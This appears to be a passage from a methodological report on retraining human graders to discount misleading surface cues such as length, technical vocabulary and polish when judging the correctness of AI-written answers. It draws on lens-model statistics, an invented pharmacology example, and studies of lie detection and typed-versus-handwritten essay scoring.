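Matching describes a judge's weights in relation to one criterion, and authorship and correctness are different criteria. Switching from one to the other changes the first regression and therefore G. A model that is badly wrong about who wrote an answer may still grade its content well. Similarly, a specialist who recognizes AI prose at a glance does not yet know whether the dose is right. To find her matching as a grader, an analyst would have to fit the first regression to the correctness of the answers she scored.

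## Deciding which cues to discount

An analyst who knows how well each cue predicts correctness in AI answers, and how much graders reward it, can decide what graders should do with it:

| How the cue relates to correctness in the answers to be graded | If graders reward it | If graders ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | Keep it | Point it out to them |
| Close to zero | Discount it | Leave it alone |
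| Negative, or positive only in some sets of answers | Discount it in scores, but use it to choose what to check | Use it only to choose what to check |

Both measurements have to match the grader's task. If length separates strong models from weak ones but not one model's right answers from its wrong ones, it belongs in the second row for someone who grades a single model. The weight graders give a cue should be measured with correctness held constant.

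Sometimes it is best not to train graders to discount a cue, because training takes time, and graders warned about a feature they already ignore may start marking answers down for it. From 2023 to 2025, reviewers at the machine learning conference ICLR gave almost no weight to long words, so training them to ignore long words would have achieved little.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A pharmacologist grades answers using three cues: length, technical vocabulary, and a checked step (whether a dose she recalculates matches the one in the answer). The cues are uncorrelated and vary as much in AI answers as in human ones.

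| Cue | Validity in human answers | Validity in AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.40 | 0 |
| Technical vocabulary | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Checked step | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Her weights fit human answers perfectly, so they have the ratio 0.40 to 0.30 to 0.40. Her consistency is R_s = 0.80, and she uses no unrecorded information (C = 0), so her achievement is G·R_e·R_s.

When cues are uncorrelated, predictability R_e is the square root of the sum of the squared validities. For human answers it is √(0.40² + 0.30² + 0.40²) = √0.41 = 0.64. Matching is 1, so

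r_a = 1 × 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.51

For AI answers, R_e is √(0² + 0.10² + 0.40²) = √0.17 = 0.41. To find G, multiply each of her weights by the cue's new validity, add the results, and divide by the two square roots:

G = (0.40·0 − 0.30·0.10 + 0.40·0.40) / (0.64 × 0.41) = 0.13 / 0.264 = 0.49

r_a = 0.49 × 0.41 × 0.80 = 0.16

Her achievement has fallen by more than two thirds, although she grades exactly as before. The same calculation shows what she would gain from each possible change, if her consistency stays at 0.80:

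| What she does with AI answers | G | r_a |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all her old weights | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Drops length only | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Drops vocabulary only | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Drops both | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Drops length and marks technical vocabulary down | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Length has no validity, but it still makes her scores less accurate by shifting them for reasons unrelated to correctness. Dropping both cues doubles her achievement, bringing it within 0.01 of the 0.33 she would reach with perfect weights.

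The more weight the grader has been giving a cue, the more valid it must be to be worth keeping at that weight. If the checked step were her only other cue, keeping her old weight on length would be better than ignoring it only if length had a validity above 0.17. For vocabulary, which she weights less, the threshold is 0.13. She could instead give a cue with a validity of 0.10 a small weight, but "ignore length" is much easier to follow than "count length a quarter as much as before".

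### Consistency can fall

The figure of 0.32 holds only if she grades as consistently with one cue as with three. If she drops two cues and the random variation in her scores stays the same size, that variation makes up a larger share of the total. Her consistency then falls from 0.80 to 0.64, and her achievement is 0.40 × 0.64 = 0.26 instead of 0.32. She gains nothing if her consistency falls to about 0.41, since 0.40 × 0.41 is the 0.16 she started with. The random variation would have to nearly double for this to happen, perhaps because she replaced her old habits with guesswork.

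Consistency will probably drop somewhat. In the field studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, judges were less consistent when the criterion was harder to predict (a correlation of 0.52 between R_e and R_s), though the laboratory studies didn't show this link. Consistency also averaged 0.74 in tasks where each cue outweighed all the lesser ones combined, as the checked step does here, compared with 0.82 in other tasks. A consistency of 0.74 would give the pharmacologist an achievement of 0.30, still far better than 0.16.

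### Why not to score a cue in reverse

Vocabulary has a validity of −0.10 in the example, but marking technical vocabulary down would raise her achievement by only 0.01 compared with ignoring it. If vocabulary had a validity of +0.10 in the next model's answers, the same policy would lower her achievement by 0.03. Marking it down is therefore better than ignoring it only if the chance that the validity stays negative is above about 75%.

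A grader can seldom be sure that a cue's correlation with correctness is negative. With 300 graded answers, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.10 runs from about −0.21 to +0.01. Even a precisely measured negative correlation may come from the mix of questions or the mix of authors. The mix of authors may explain the negative correlation for complex wording in AI-assisted scientific papers.

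Su and colleagues gave mathematics problems to two small models, and the results show how the mix of questions affects answer length. One model, DeepScaler, wrote an average of 1,691 tokens on problems that both models solved in all ten attempts, and 2,833 on problems that only DeepScaler solved every time. All these answers were right, so a grader who took marks off for length would have penalized DeepScaler for solving harder problems.

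A length cut-off also transfers badly from one model to another. On a set of school mathematics problems, another model's wrong answers averaged 842 tokens, while DeepScaler's right answers averaged 1,375. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) nevertheless suggests treating reasoning under about 5,000 characters as a sign of accuracy. It found that DeepSeek R1's reasoning on medical questions averaged 8,118 characters when the model was wrong and 3,648 when it was right. The published test statistics imply that this comparison included only about seven wrong answers. The difference may well be real, but that is too few errors, all from one model, to set a cut-off.

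Reverse scoring can also weaken the cue it relies on if developers train models on the scores. Su and colleagues trained a model to prefer shorter answers, whether or not they were right. Its accuracy held up fairly well, and most of the shortening came from wrong answers, which had been much longer than right ones. After such training, length would probably be a weaker sign of an error.

A negative cue is safer for deciding which answers to check than for grading them, because a mistaken warning then wastes a few minutes instead of causing a wrong grade. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that errors were especially common in responses over 10,000 tokens across six sets of mathematics problems, and it recommends using length to identify attempts that have probably failed.

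Stronger cues save more checking time. If 80% of answers are right and technical vocabulary has a validity of −0.10, about 23% of the answers in the more technical half are wrong, against 17% in the other half. Starting with the more technical half would turn up about 23 wrong answers per 100 checked, instead of the 20 expected from checking in random order, which is hardly worth the trouble. Very long mathematical working is a much better guide to which answers to check first.

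### Wrong weights or missing cues

In the example, the pharmacologist's achievement falls from 0.51 to 0.16. About half of that fall occurs because the three cues now predict less. Even with perfect weights she could reach only 0.33, so retraining her to weigh these cues better cannot recover the drop from 0.51 to 0.33. Her outdated weights account for the rest of the fall.

An analyst can diagnose any group of graders in the same way by comparing three numbers: their actual achievement, their achievement with the best weights at their present consistency (R_e·R_s), and their achievement with the best weights and perfect consistency (R_e). The last row of the table below comes from research on lie detection. C is assumed to be zero in all four rows.

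| Judgments | Actual | Best weights | Best weights, perfect consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: human answers | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Example: AI answers, old weights | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Example: AI answers, two cues dropped | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Lie detection | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

A large gap between the first two columns calls for retraining. If the last column is low, graders need better information.

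People are poor at detecting lies, and many psychologists blamed this on false beliefs about how liars behave. In surveys in 58 countries, for example, avoiding eye contact was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested this explanation against the possibility that lies leave few visible traces. They combined studies of how 66 cues related to people's judgments and compared the results with studies of how cues related to actual lying.

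Despite what people said in surveys, the judges hardly relied on eye contact. Its correlation with judgments of lying was only −0.15, compared with −0.59 for an impression of competence. Across 57 cues, those more strongly associated with lying also tended to influence judgments more strongly (a correlation of 0.59). Judges did overreact to cues. For instance, detailed statements were less often lies (−0.20), but judges treated detail as a stronger sign of honesty than it was (−0.37). This does little harm to matching, because they overreacted to almost all cues to about the same degree and G depends only on the relative weights.

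Hartwig and Bond broke down the typical accuracy of 0.21 as

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

where 0.36 is R_e, 0.63 is R_s and 0.93 is G. Perfect weights would raise accuracy only to 0.23, so they blamed weak cues much more than wrong ones. They also advised researchers to establish that judges use the wrong cues before trying to correct them. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, fits their conclusion fairly well, since training improved accuracy by only about a third of a standard deviation.

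The 0.93 is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond calculated G instead of measuring it. They took the other three figures from different sets of studies and assumed that C was zero. If C were between 0.02 and 0.06, the range they took from a meta-analysis of other kinds of judgment, G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. If C were 0.17, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, G would be 0.38. The 0.38 probably doesn't apply to lie detection, where most judges were not experts, but anyone who studies specialist graders should measure G directly.

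Later work suggests that judges could do much better, even with "weak" cues. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) found that statistical combinations of cues identified lies with nearly 70% accuracy, while people manage about 54%. This is consistent with the earlier R_e of 0.36, because when lies and truths are equally common, a yes-or-no prediction with a correlation of 0.36 is right 68% of the time.

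Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, improved people's judgments by having them drop cues. In the larger of two direct comparisons, with 405 participants, people who judged statements by level of detail alone correctly identified 66.4% of lies and truths, compared with 59.1% for those who also considered three other cues. The smaller comparison also favored using detail alone (58.9% against 54.3%), but Verschuere and colleagues regard it as weak evidence. Dropping cues may have improved how participants weighted the cues, how consistently they judged, or both.

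It matters which cue remains. In another experiment by Verschuere and colleagues, ratings of detail separated lies from truths by 1.73 standard deviations, but ratings of how much the speaker looked away separated them by only 0.21. The researchers acknowledge that detail may stop working if liars learn to add it. Language models already add detail to wrong answers with ease, so graders should use the method from these experiments but not rely on detail as the cue.

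The German chat messages in Laubrock's study are the opposite case, in which the cues were present but judges misread them. In a separate experiment, people's judgments distinguished the AI messages from the students' with an AUC of 0.82. The confidence ratings of GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34 on the same messages, depending on the prompt, so it ranked them backwards. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.69 to 0.90. Since people and a larger model could judge the same messages well, the small model's errors were not due to a lack of information in the messages.

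Graders of AI answers may have both problems, as the pharmacologist does. Hartwig and Bond speculate that people's intuitions about lying are fairly good because people get enough corrective feedback in everyday life. A specialist's intuitions about prose come from human writing, and she may seldom learn which AI answers were wrong. Her matching could therefore easily be lower than a lie-catcher's.

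### What to provide when cues are missing

If the best weights would still leave accuracy too low, graders need new information. Suppose the pharmacologist has dropped length and vocabulary and has time to check a second step, also with a validity of 0.40. If the two checks are uncorrelated, their combined predictability is √(0.40² + 0.40²) = 0.57, and her achievement at a consistency of 0.80 rises from 0.32 to 0.45. A third such check would raise it to 0.55, above what she achieved on human answers. Checks on the same answer probably overlap, which reduces the gain. If the first two correlate at 0.30, her achievement with both is 0.40, still more than she could get by reweighting the original cues.

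A calculator that recomputes doses from the patient's data, or a reference table open beside the answer, might also let her do a second check without taking more time.

Another option is to change what the answers contain. Hartwig and Bond recommend this approach in lie detection, where interviewers can make lies easier to spot instead of training people to spot them. In one experiment they describe, judges were more accurate when suspects told their story in reverse order, which is harder for someone who is making it up. A company could instruct its model to state every intermediate value with its unit. This wouldn't make the answers more correct by itself, but it would make an error in the middle of a calculation easier to find.

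### When to measure again

A decision about a cue applies only to answers like those the analyst studied. Four kinds of change call for a new measurement:

- **A new model.** It may write at a different length or make different mistakes, as Su and colleagues' two models did.
- **A new type of task.** A cue that works for dosing questions may not work for questions about drug interactions.
- **A changed prompt or length limit.** A cap that nearly every answer reaches leaves length useless as a cue.
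- **Training on the graders' scores.** The model may learn to produce whatever the graders now reward, including any new cue they have been taught to use.

How often a model is right when it uses a given confidence phrase can change a lot from one task to another. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) calculated how often each of seven models was right when it used a phrase such as "fairly certain". When they used those rates to predict each model's accuracy, the predictions were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on other datasets. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also carried over poorly, with an average correlation of 0.21 between datasets. More accurate models were more consistent. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*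 (2026) measured the models' internal confidence instead of their accuracy and found the ranking somewhat more stable, but the confidence behind each phrase still changed with the type and difficulty of the questions.

Counting cues takes less work than establishing correctness and doesn't require an answer key. An analyst can therefore track the average and spread of each cue in every new batch of answers, and measure its validity again when either changes noticeably. The analyst should also remeasure validity for every new model, even if the counts are stable, because a new model can write answers of the same length and style with quite different errors.

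A repeat study can be fairly small if graders rely only on strong cues. With 200 answers, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 0.14 either way, which is small enough to show that a cue with a validity of 0.40 has stopped working. Reliably detecting a change in vocabulary's validity from −0.10 to +0.10 would take about 390 answers from each model. Graders would need a study of that size for every new model if they scored vocabulary in reverse, but not if they ignored it.

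## Retraining graders and checking that it worked

Once an analyst has decided which cues to discount, graders have to change habits that have worked well for years. Examiners faced a similar problem when some candidates began typing their essays while others still wrote by hand.

### Typed essays among handwritten ones

Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992), in *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?*, compared scores for handwritten and typed versions of the same essays for the testing company ETS, which was preparing new tests for beginning teachers. Each student had written one essay by hand and another on a word processor. The researchers made a typed copy of each handwritten essay and a handwritten copy of each typed one, and had readers score the versions mixed together. Handwritten versions got higher scores on average, whichever way the student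 had originally written the essay.

The researchers then changed the readers' training and repeated the experiment with new readers. The gap shrank by about 25%. *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores* (Russell and Tao, 2004) reports that the new training told readers about the gap and instructed them to apply the same criteria to both versions. But ETS had also double-spaced the typed essays to make them look longer, so training may not explain the whole reduction. When Russell and Tao tested double spacing separately on school essays, it didn't reliably raise scores, which suggests that the training caused most of the reduction.

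Their study also helps explain the gap. Two readers marked errors in 30 essays and found an average of 8.2 spelling mistakes in the typed versions and 4.7 in the handwritten ones. In interviews, raters said they expected typed text to be a finished product, and some felt closer to a student whose handwriting they could see. Form can change a score even when the content stays the same. Typing made these raters stricter, whereas polished AI prose is more likely to make graders generous.

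Russell and Tao tested a fuller kind of training in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores* (2004). They used 60 essays by eighth-grade students and added up two raters' scores for each version, giving a total between 4 and 20. All 12 raters, most of them English teachers, had three hours of ordinary training. Four of them then received additional training in five parts:

1. They reviewed earlier research on the gap.
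2. They compared handwritten and typed versions of the same essays, noting differences in apparent length and in how visible the errors were.
3. They scored four essays in both forms and discussed why their scores differed.
4. The trainers suggested keeping a mental count of mechanical errors while reading.
5. The trainers encouraged them to think about what was influencing their judgment before they settled on a score.

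| Raters | Handwritten | Typed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with ordinary training | 15.30 | 14.02 | 1.28 |
| Four with additional training | 15.07 | 15.22 | −0.15 |

The original gap between handwritten and typed essays was nearly half a standard deviation. The additional training apparently closed it by raising the scores of typed essays, since handwritten ones scored about the same in both groups.

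The result is promising but tentative. The four trained raters were different people from the other eight, and nobody measured the trained raters' gap before the training. The published test implies a margin of error of about 0.9 points around the −0.15, so much of the gap could have remained. The task was also easier than a grader's, because both versions contained the same words and raters could see that the typeface deserved no weight. Length and technical vocabulary, by contrast, may still predict correctness in some AI answers, as they did in most of the human work that graders learned from.

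Russell and Tao also tried disguising the cue by printing the typed essays in a font that resembled handwriting. The average score rose to 15.75 and the penalty disappeared. But four of the eight raters complained that the font was hard to read, and two others said they had tended to score on general impression. A company could strip the headings and bold text from AI answers before grading, but it should check that graders can still find the steps they need to test.

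### How people relearn cues

Laboratory experiments provide more evidence on how people learn to weight cues, though mostly with simple tasks. Typically, a participant predicts a number from several cues, over about a hundred trials. Outcome feedback gives the correct value after each prediction, as an answer key would for a grader. Cognitive feedback describes how much weight the participant gave each cue, such as a grader's weight on answer length. Task information describes how the cues actually relate to the number being predicted, such as the measured relationship between length and correctness.

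Karelaia and Hogarth compared participants' performance in the first and last blocks of trials. The table shows achievement and the product of matching and consistency, G·R_s, which measures how well people use the cues regardless of how much the cues can predict:

| Feedback | r_a at the start | Gain in r_a | G·R_s at the start | Gain in G·R_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
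| Outcome | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Participants given task information gained the most, but they also started lowest and so had the most room to improve. After controlling for starting level and differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth still found that task information added 0.08 to 0.12 to G·R_s. They found no such effect on achievement, and no evidence that outcome or cognitive feedback improved either measure.

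An extra 0.10 in G·R_s would help a grader only modestly. The pharmacologist in the invented three-cue example has a G·R_s of 0.39 on AI answers and an achievement of 0.16. Raising her G·R_s to 0.49 would increase her achievement to 0.20, while dropping both misleading cues could increase it to 0.32.

Outcome feedback can make performance worse, as Hammond, Summers and Deane found in a 1973 experiment summarized in Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999). A likely reason is that when cues are imperfect, even the best weights produce many misses, so a learner who responds to every miss by changing the weights will keep abandoning good ones.

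Learning from outcomes is also slow when people have to replace old weights. In another experiment that Holzworth describes, 29 nurses made 200 predictions from three cues and saw the correct value each time. They ranked the cues properly within the first 20 trials. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the predictive values of the best cue and the worthless one, and the nurses didn't get the new ranking right until the third block of 20 trials after the switch. If the pharmacologist needed 60 answers at fifteen minutes each, relearning would take her 15 hours, and someone would first have to establish which answers were correct.

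Showing people how much weight they give each cue seems to add little unless they also know the right weights. Holzworth reports that Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) found a benefit only when participants also had task information, and only in highly predictable tasks. Surface cues predict correctness in AI answers rather poorly, so the benefit for graders may be small.

Task information can fail too. When Schmitt, Coyle and Saari (1977) gave students a task with highly overlapping cues, those who received no task information matched the true weights better than those who received coefficients. Cues in text also overlap heavily, so a table with separate figures for length, headings and technical terms might confuse graders. If all three have little validity, a single instruction to ignore them would be easier to follow.

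Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, also found little benefit from extra feedback. Over 300 trials, 972 students predicted whether a left or a right arrow would appear, using the shape of a figure and the direction of the bars that formed it. They all saw the correct arrow after each prediction, and most also received periodic messages. These gave their percentage of correct predictions, how well each cue predicted the arrow, how much they relied on each cue, or both of the last two. No kind of message consistently improved accuracy. But when one cue was worthless, students who were shown how poorly it had recently predicted the arrow learned faster at first, although their advantage had disappeared by the last 100 trials. Castellan concluded that people should get reminders when a cue is irrelevant.

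Practice alone may not remove the influence of such a cue. Castellan (1973), in *Multiple-cue probability learning with irrelevant cues*, tested 595 students on tasks with different numbers of irrelevant cues. These cues did less harm as the students practised, but some harm persisted over 400 trials. They did the most harm when the relevant cue was moderately valid. A grader is in much the same position when the relevant cue is a quick content check that catches only some errors.

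In three experiments reported in *Learning in a changing environment*, Speekenbrink and Shanks found that people responded to both abrupt and gradual changes in what the cues meant. Participants also had good insight into what they had learned, whereas many judges report weights that differ from the ones they actually use. Castellan and Swaine (1977), also listed in Holzworth's bibliography, changed the cues' validities on five successive days, and participants adapted faster each day. Graders who have relearned their cues for one model may therefore adjust more quickly to the next.

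Discussion seems to help when cues become more or less reliable. Ruffner and Muchinsky (1978), in *The influence of shifting cue validity distributions and group discussion feedback*, had 96 students predict exam results from several cues. Group discussion improved performance only when the cues' validities shifted. But Holzworth summarizes a series of studies by Andersson in which learning with a partner could be disruptive if neither person knew the task, or if they didn't know which of them did.

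### A training session for graders

Few trials appear to have tested this kind of training directly on AI answers. The trivia players got better at choosing between two AI systems, but they may only have learned which system to trust. A half-day session would therefore have to draw on the research on typed essays and on laboratory studies.

The session could begin by showing graders, side by side, how well each cue has been measured to predict correctness in human and AI answers. A general warning that polished answers can be wrong is probably not enough. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), whose work Holzworth includes, told participants that the cues were imperfect predictors and that they should treat the task statistically, but this didn't improve the participants' performance.

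Giving graders only the numbers may also fail when the numbers contradict what a cue's name suggests. Holzworth describes a 1971 study by Miller in which 444 clinicians, statisticians and students predicted exam results from three cues. Although all of them knew the cues' true correlations with the results, everyone except the statisticians did worse when a false label made a cue's correlation seem illogical. A pharmacologist may find "Technical vocabulary: −0.10" just as illogical. The trainer should therefore go through a few well-worded wrong answers from her field and explain why a model can use the right terms and still give the wrong dose.

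Each grader would then see the weight she gives each feature beside that feature's validity. New graders won't have scored enough answers to estimate their own weights, so they may have to look at the group's instead. The weights should come from a regression on graders' actual scores, not from their own descriptions of how they grade. In a 1970 experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, 96 students tried to predict another person's judgments. Those who saw weights estimated from that person's judgments did much better than those who saw his own description of how he judged.

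The main exercise would use matched pairs of answers. In some pairs, the content is the same but one version is plain and the other polished. A language model can write the polished version, and a specialist should confirm that no claim has changed. In the others, both answers are equally polished but only one is correct, like the two drug infusion answers that differed by an inverted fraction. The error should carry through the rest of the answer, or graders will learn to look for contradictions that real errors may not produce.

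The session should include all four combinations (right and polished, right and plain, wrong and polished, wrong and plain) in equal numbers. If every wrong answer is polished, graders will learn to treat polish as a sign of error. They should score the answers separately, in mixed order, before they see which ones are versions of the same answer. A grader who gave 8 to the polished version and 6 to the plain one then has direct evidence of how much polish affects her scores.

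After everyone has recorded their scores, someone who has the answer key and knows the measured validities would lead a discussion of the differences. Graders would then practise on new answers and note which claims they had tested. Noting the claims gives graders a definite task, as the error count does in Russell and Tao's training.

### Checking weights, accuracy and consistency

A grader can repeat everything the trainer said and still score answers as she did before. The organization should therefore test graders on answers that did not appear in the session, mixed into ordinary work if possible, and preferably use a comparison group. It could train a random half of the graders first and the rest a month later, with both halves scoring test answers at the start and again before the second half is trained. If only the trained half changes, the training is the likely cause. Without a comparison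 group, the organization might credit the training with a change that was happening anyway. Reviewers at the ICLR conference, for example, stopped rewarding long words without any training.

The analyst first refits the regression of scores on cues, with correctness included, to check whether graders' weights on the cues have changed. Detecting a fall in the correlation between length and score from 0.23 to zero takes about 290 scored answers before training and another 290 afterwards. Matched pairs require fewer answers. If different graders score the plain and polished versions, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of two points, 60 pairs give a margin of error of about half a point for the average number of points that polish adds.

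Putting less weight on surface cues helps only if graders become more accurate, so the second check compares their scores with the criterion. The correlation between the two, called achievement (r_a), should rise relative to the comparison group. If the weight on length falls but achievement doesn't change, graders may have switched to another surface cue or become less consistent. The cues may also predict the criterion too weakly for better weights to help much.

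Consistency, as measured by R_s, is harder to interpret, because R_s can also fall when a grader starts to rely on checks that nobody recorded. A better test is to give her some of the same answers a few weeks later and see whether she scores them the same way. Agreement between graders also helps, although they can agree because they share a bias.

In Russell and Tao's experiment, the added training had no clear effect on agreement. The correlation between two raters' total scores was higher among trained raters for typed essays (0.74 against 0.67) but lower for handwritten ones (0.68 against 0.74). The trained raters gave exactly the same total less often but came within one point of each other more often. With so few trained raters, these differences may be due to chance.

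It is also unclear how long the effects of retraining last. Brehmer and Lindberg (1973), also in Holzworth's bibliography, found no forgetting after a week when people had learned to use a single cue. But a grader who spends the following month reading reports by human colleagues will be practising the weights she gave these features before retraining. Farnum and colleagues recommended monitoring the handwriting gap throughout live scoring, even though they expected the gap to have little or no effect on who passed. Grading of AI answers could be monitored in the same way by including a few matched pairs in each month's work.

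### Testing for overcorrection

Training can also push graders too far. A grader who has just seen a dozen well-written mistakes may start to treat good writing as a fault. The four combinations of polish and correctness make this visible. In this invented example, each figure is an average score out of 10:

| Answers | Before training | Successful training | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, polished | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
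| Right, plain | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Wrong, polished | 6.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, plain | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Average value of polish | +1.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Average value of being right | +2.0 | +4.0 | +3.5 |

The overcorrected graders distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better than before, so their training would look successful if developers tested only accuracy. But they also take a point off for good writing, and a model trained on their scores could learn to write badly.

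In Russell and Tao's study, untrained raters scored typed essays 0.47 points lower than handwritten ones for grammar, spelling and punctuation, while trained raters scored them 0.20 points higher. The small reversal could easily be chance, but reversals like it are worth checking for after retraining.

Graders can also overcorrect by becoming harsher towards everything. Suppose they review 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Before training they accept 90 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones, and afterwards 70 and 40. They now accept a third fewer wrong answers, but they also reject 20 more right ones, so they still make the correct decision on 65% of answers. The organization should therefore always report both kinds of error. If it wants harsher grading, it could raise the pass mark without any training.

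Graders who learn to ignore length and vocabulary in AI answers may also ignore them in human answers, where they are still informative. To detect this, the organization needs to have graders score a set of human answers of known correctness both before and after training. If their accuracy falls, they have started to discount these features in human answers too.

### Whether graders should know which answers are AI-written

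Graders who work only on a model's answers know the source already. The question matters when human and AI answers arrive together, for instance in a comparison between a model and specialists. The pharmacologist's example shows what the source is worth, using her three cues and a consistency of 0.80 throughout:

| Weights | r_a on human answers | r_a on AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights for all answers | 0.51 | 0.16 |
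| Ignores length and vocabulary in all answers | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weights halfway between the best for each source | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Knows the source, ignores both cues only in AI answers | 0.51 | 0.32 |

The grader can in principle do well on both kinds of answer if they are labeled, but without labels she has to sacrifice accuracy on one kind to gain it on the other.

A grader may find it hard to keep separate weights for human and AI answers. Holzworth reports an experiment by Brehmer (1973) in which 96 students learned two single-cue prediction tasks at the same time. They responded differently to the two tasks, but the difference was smaller than when they learned each task alone. The weaker cue also interfered with the stronger one more than the stronger interfered with the weaker. Grading human and AI answers in separate batches would probably reduce such interference.

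Labels can also introduce bias. One of Russell and Tao's untrained raters noticed that she was applying different standards to typed and handwritten essays. A grader who distrusts AI might likewise mark down every answer labeled as AI. This wouldn't change the ranking of the AI answers, but it would skew a comparison with human ones.

An organization can measure this by showing the true source of each answer to a random half of its graders and hiding it from the rest. For the AI answers, it can then fit

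Y = α_i + λ·L + δ·L·P + ε

where Y is the score, α_i is a separate baseline for each answer i, L is 1 if the grader saw the label and 0 if not, and P is how far the answer's polish lies above or below the average. Because every answer has its own baseline, the comparison is between graders who read the same text. λ is the change in score that the label causes for an answer of average polish, and δ is the change in the weight graders give to polish. If graders use the label only to discount a cue they would otherwise reward, δ will be negative and λ close to zero. A clearly negative λ means that they are penalizing the source itself.

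When graders compare human and AI answers directly, hiding the labels is safer, even though it makes their weights somewhat less accurate, because a penalty for the source would bias the result. Hiding them will only partly work, since many specialists will guess the source from the style. For other work, graders should know the source if λ is small and their achievement is higher with labels than without. The labels also need to be reliable, and a specialist's answer polished by a model fits neither category. Its content may deserve as much trust as a human expert's, but its vocabulary should get no more weight than a model's.
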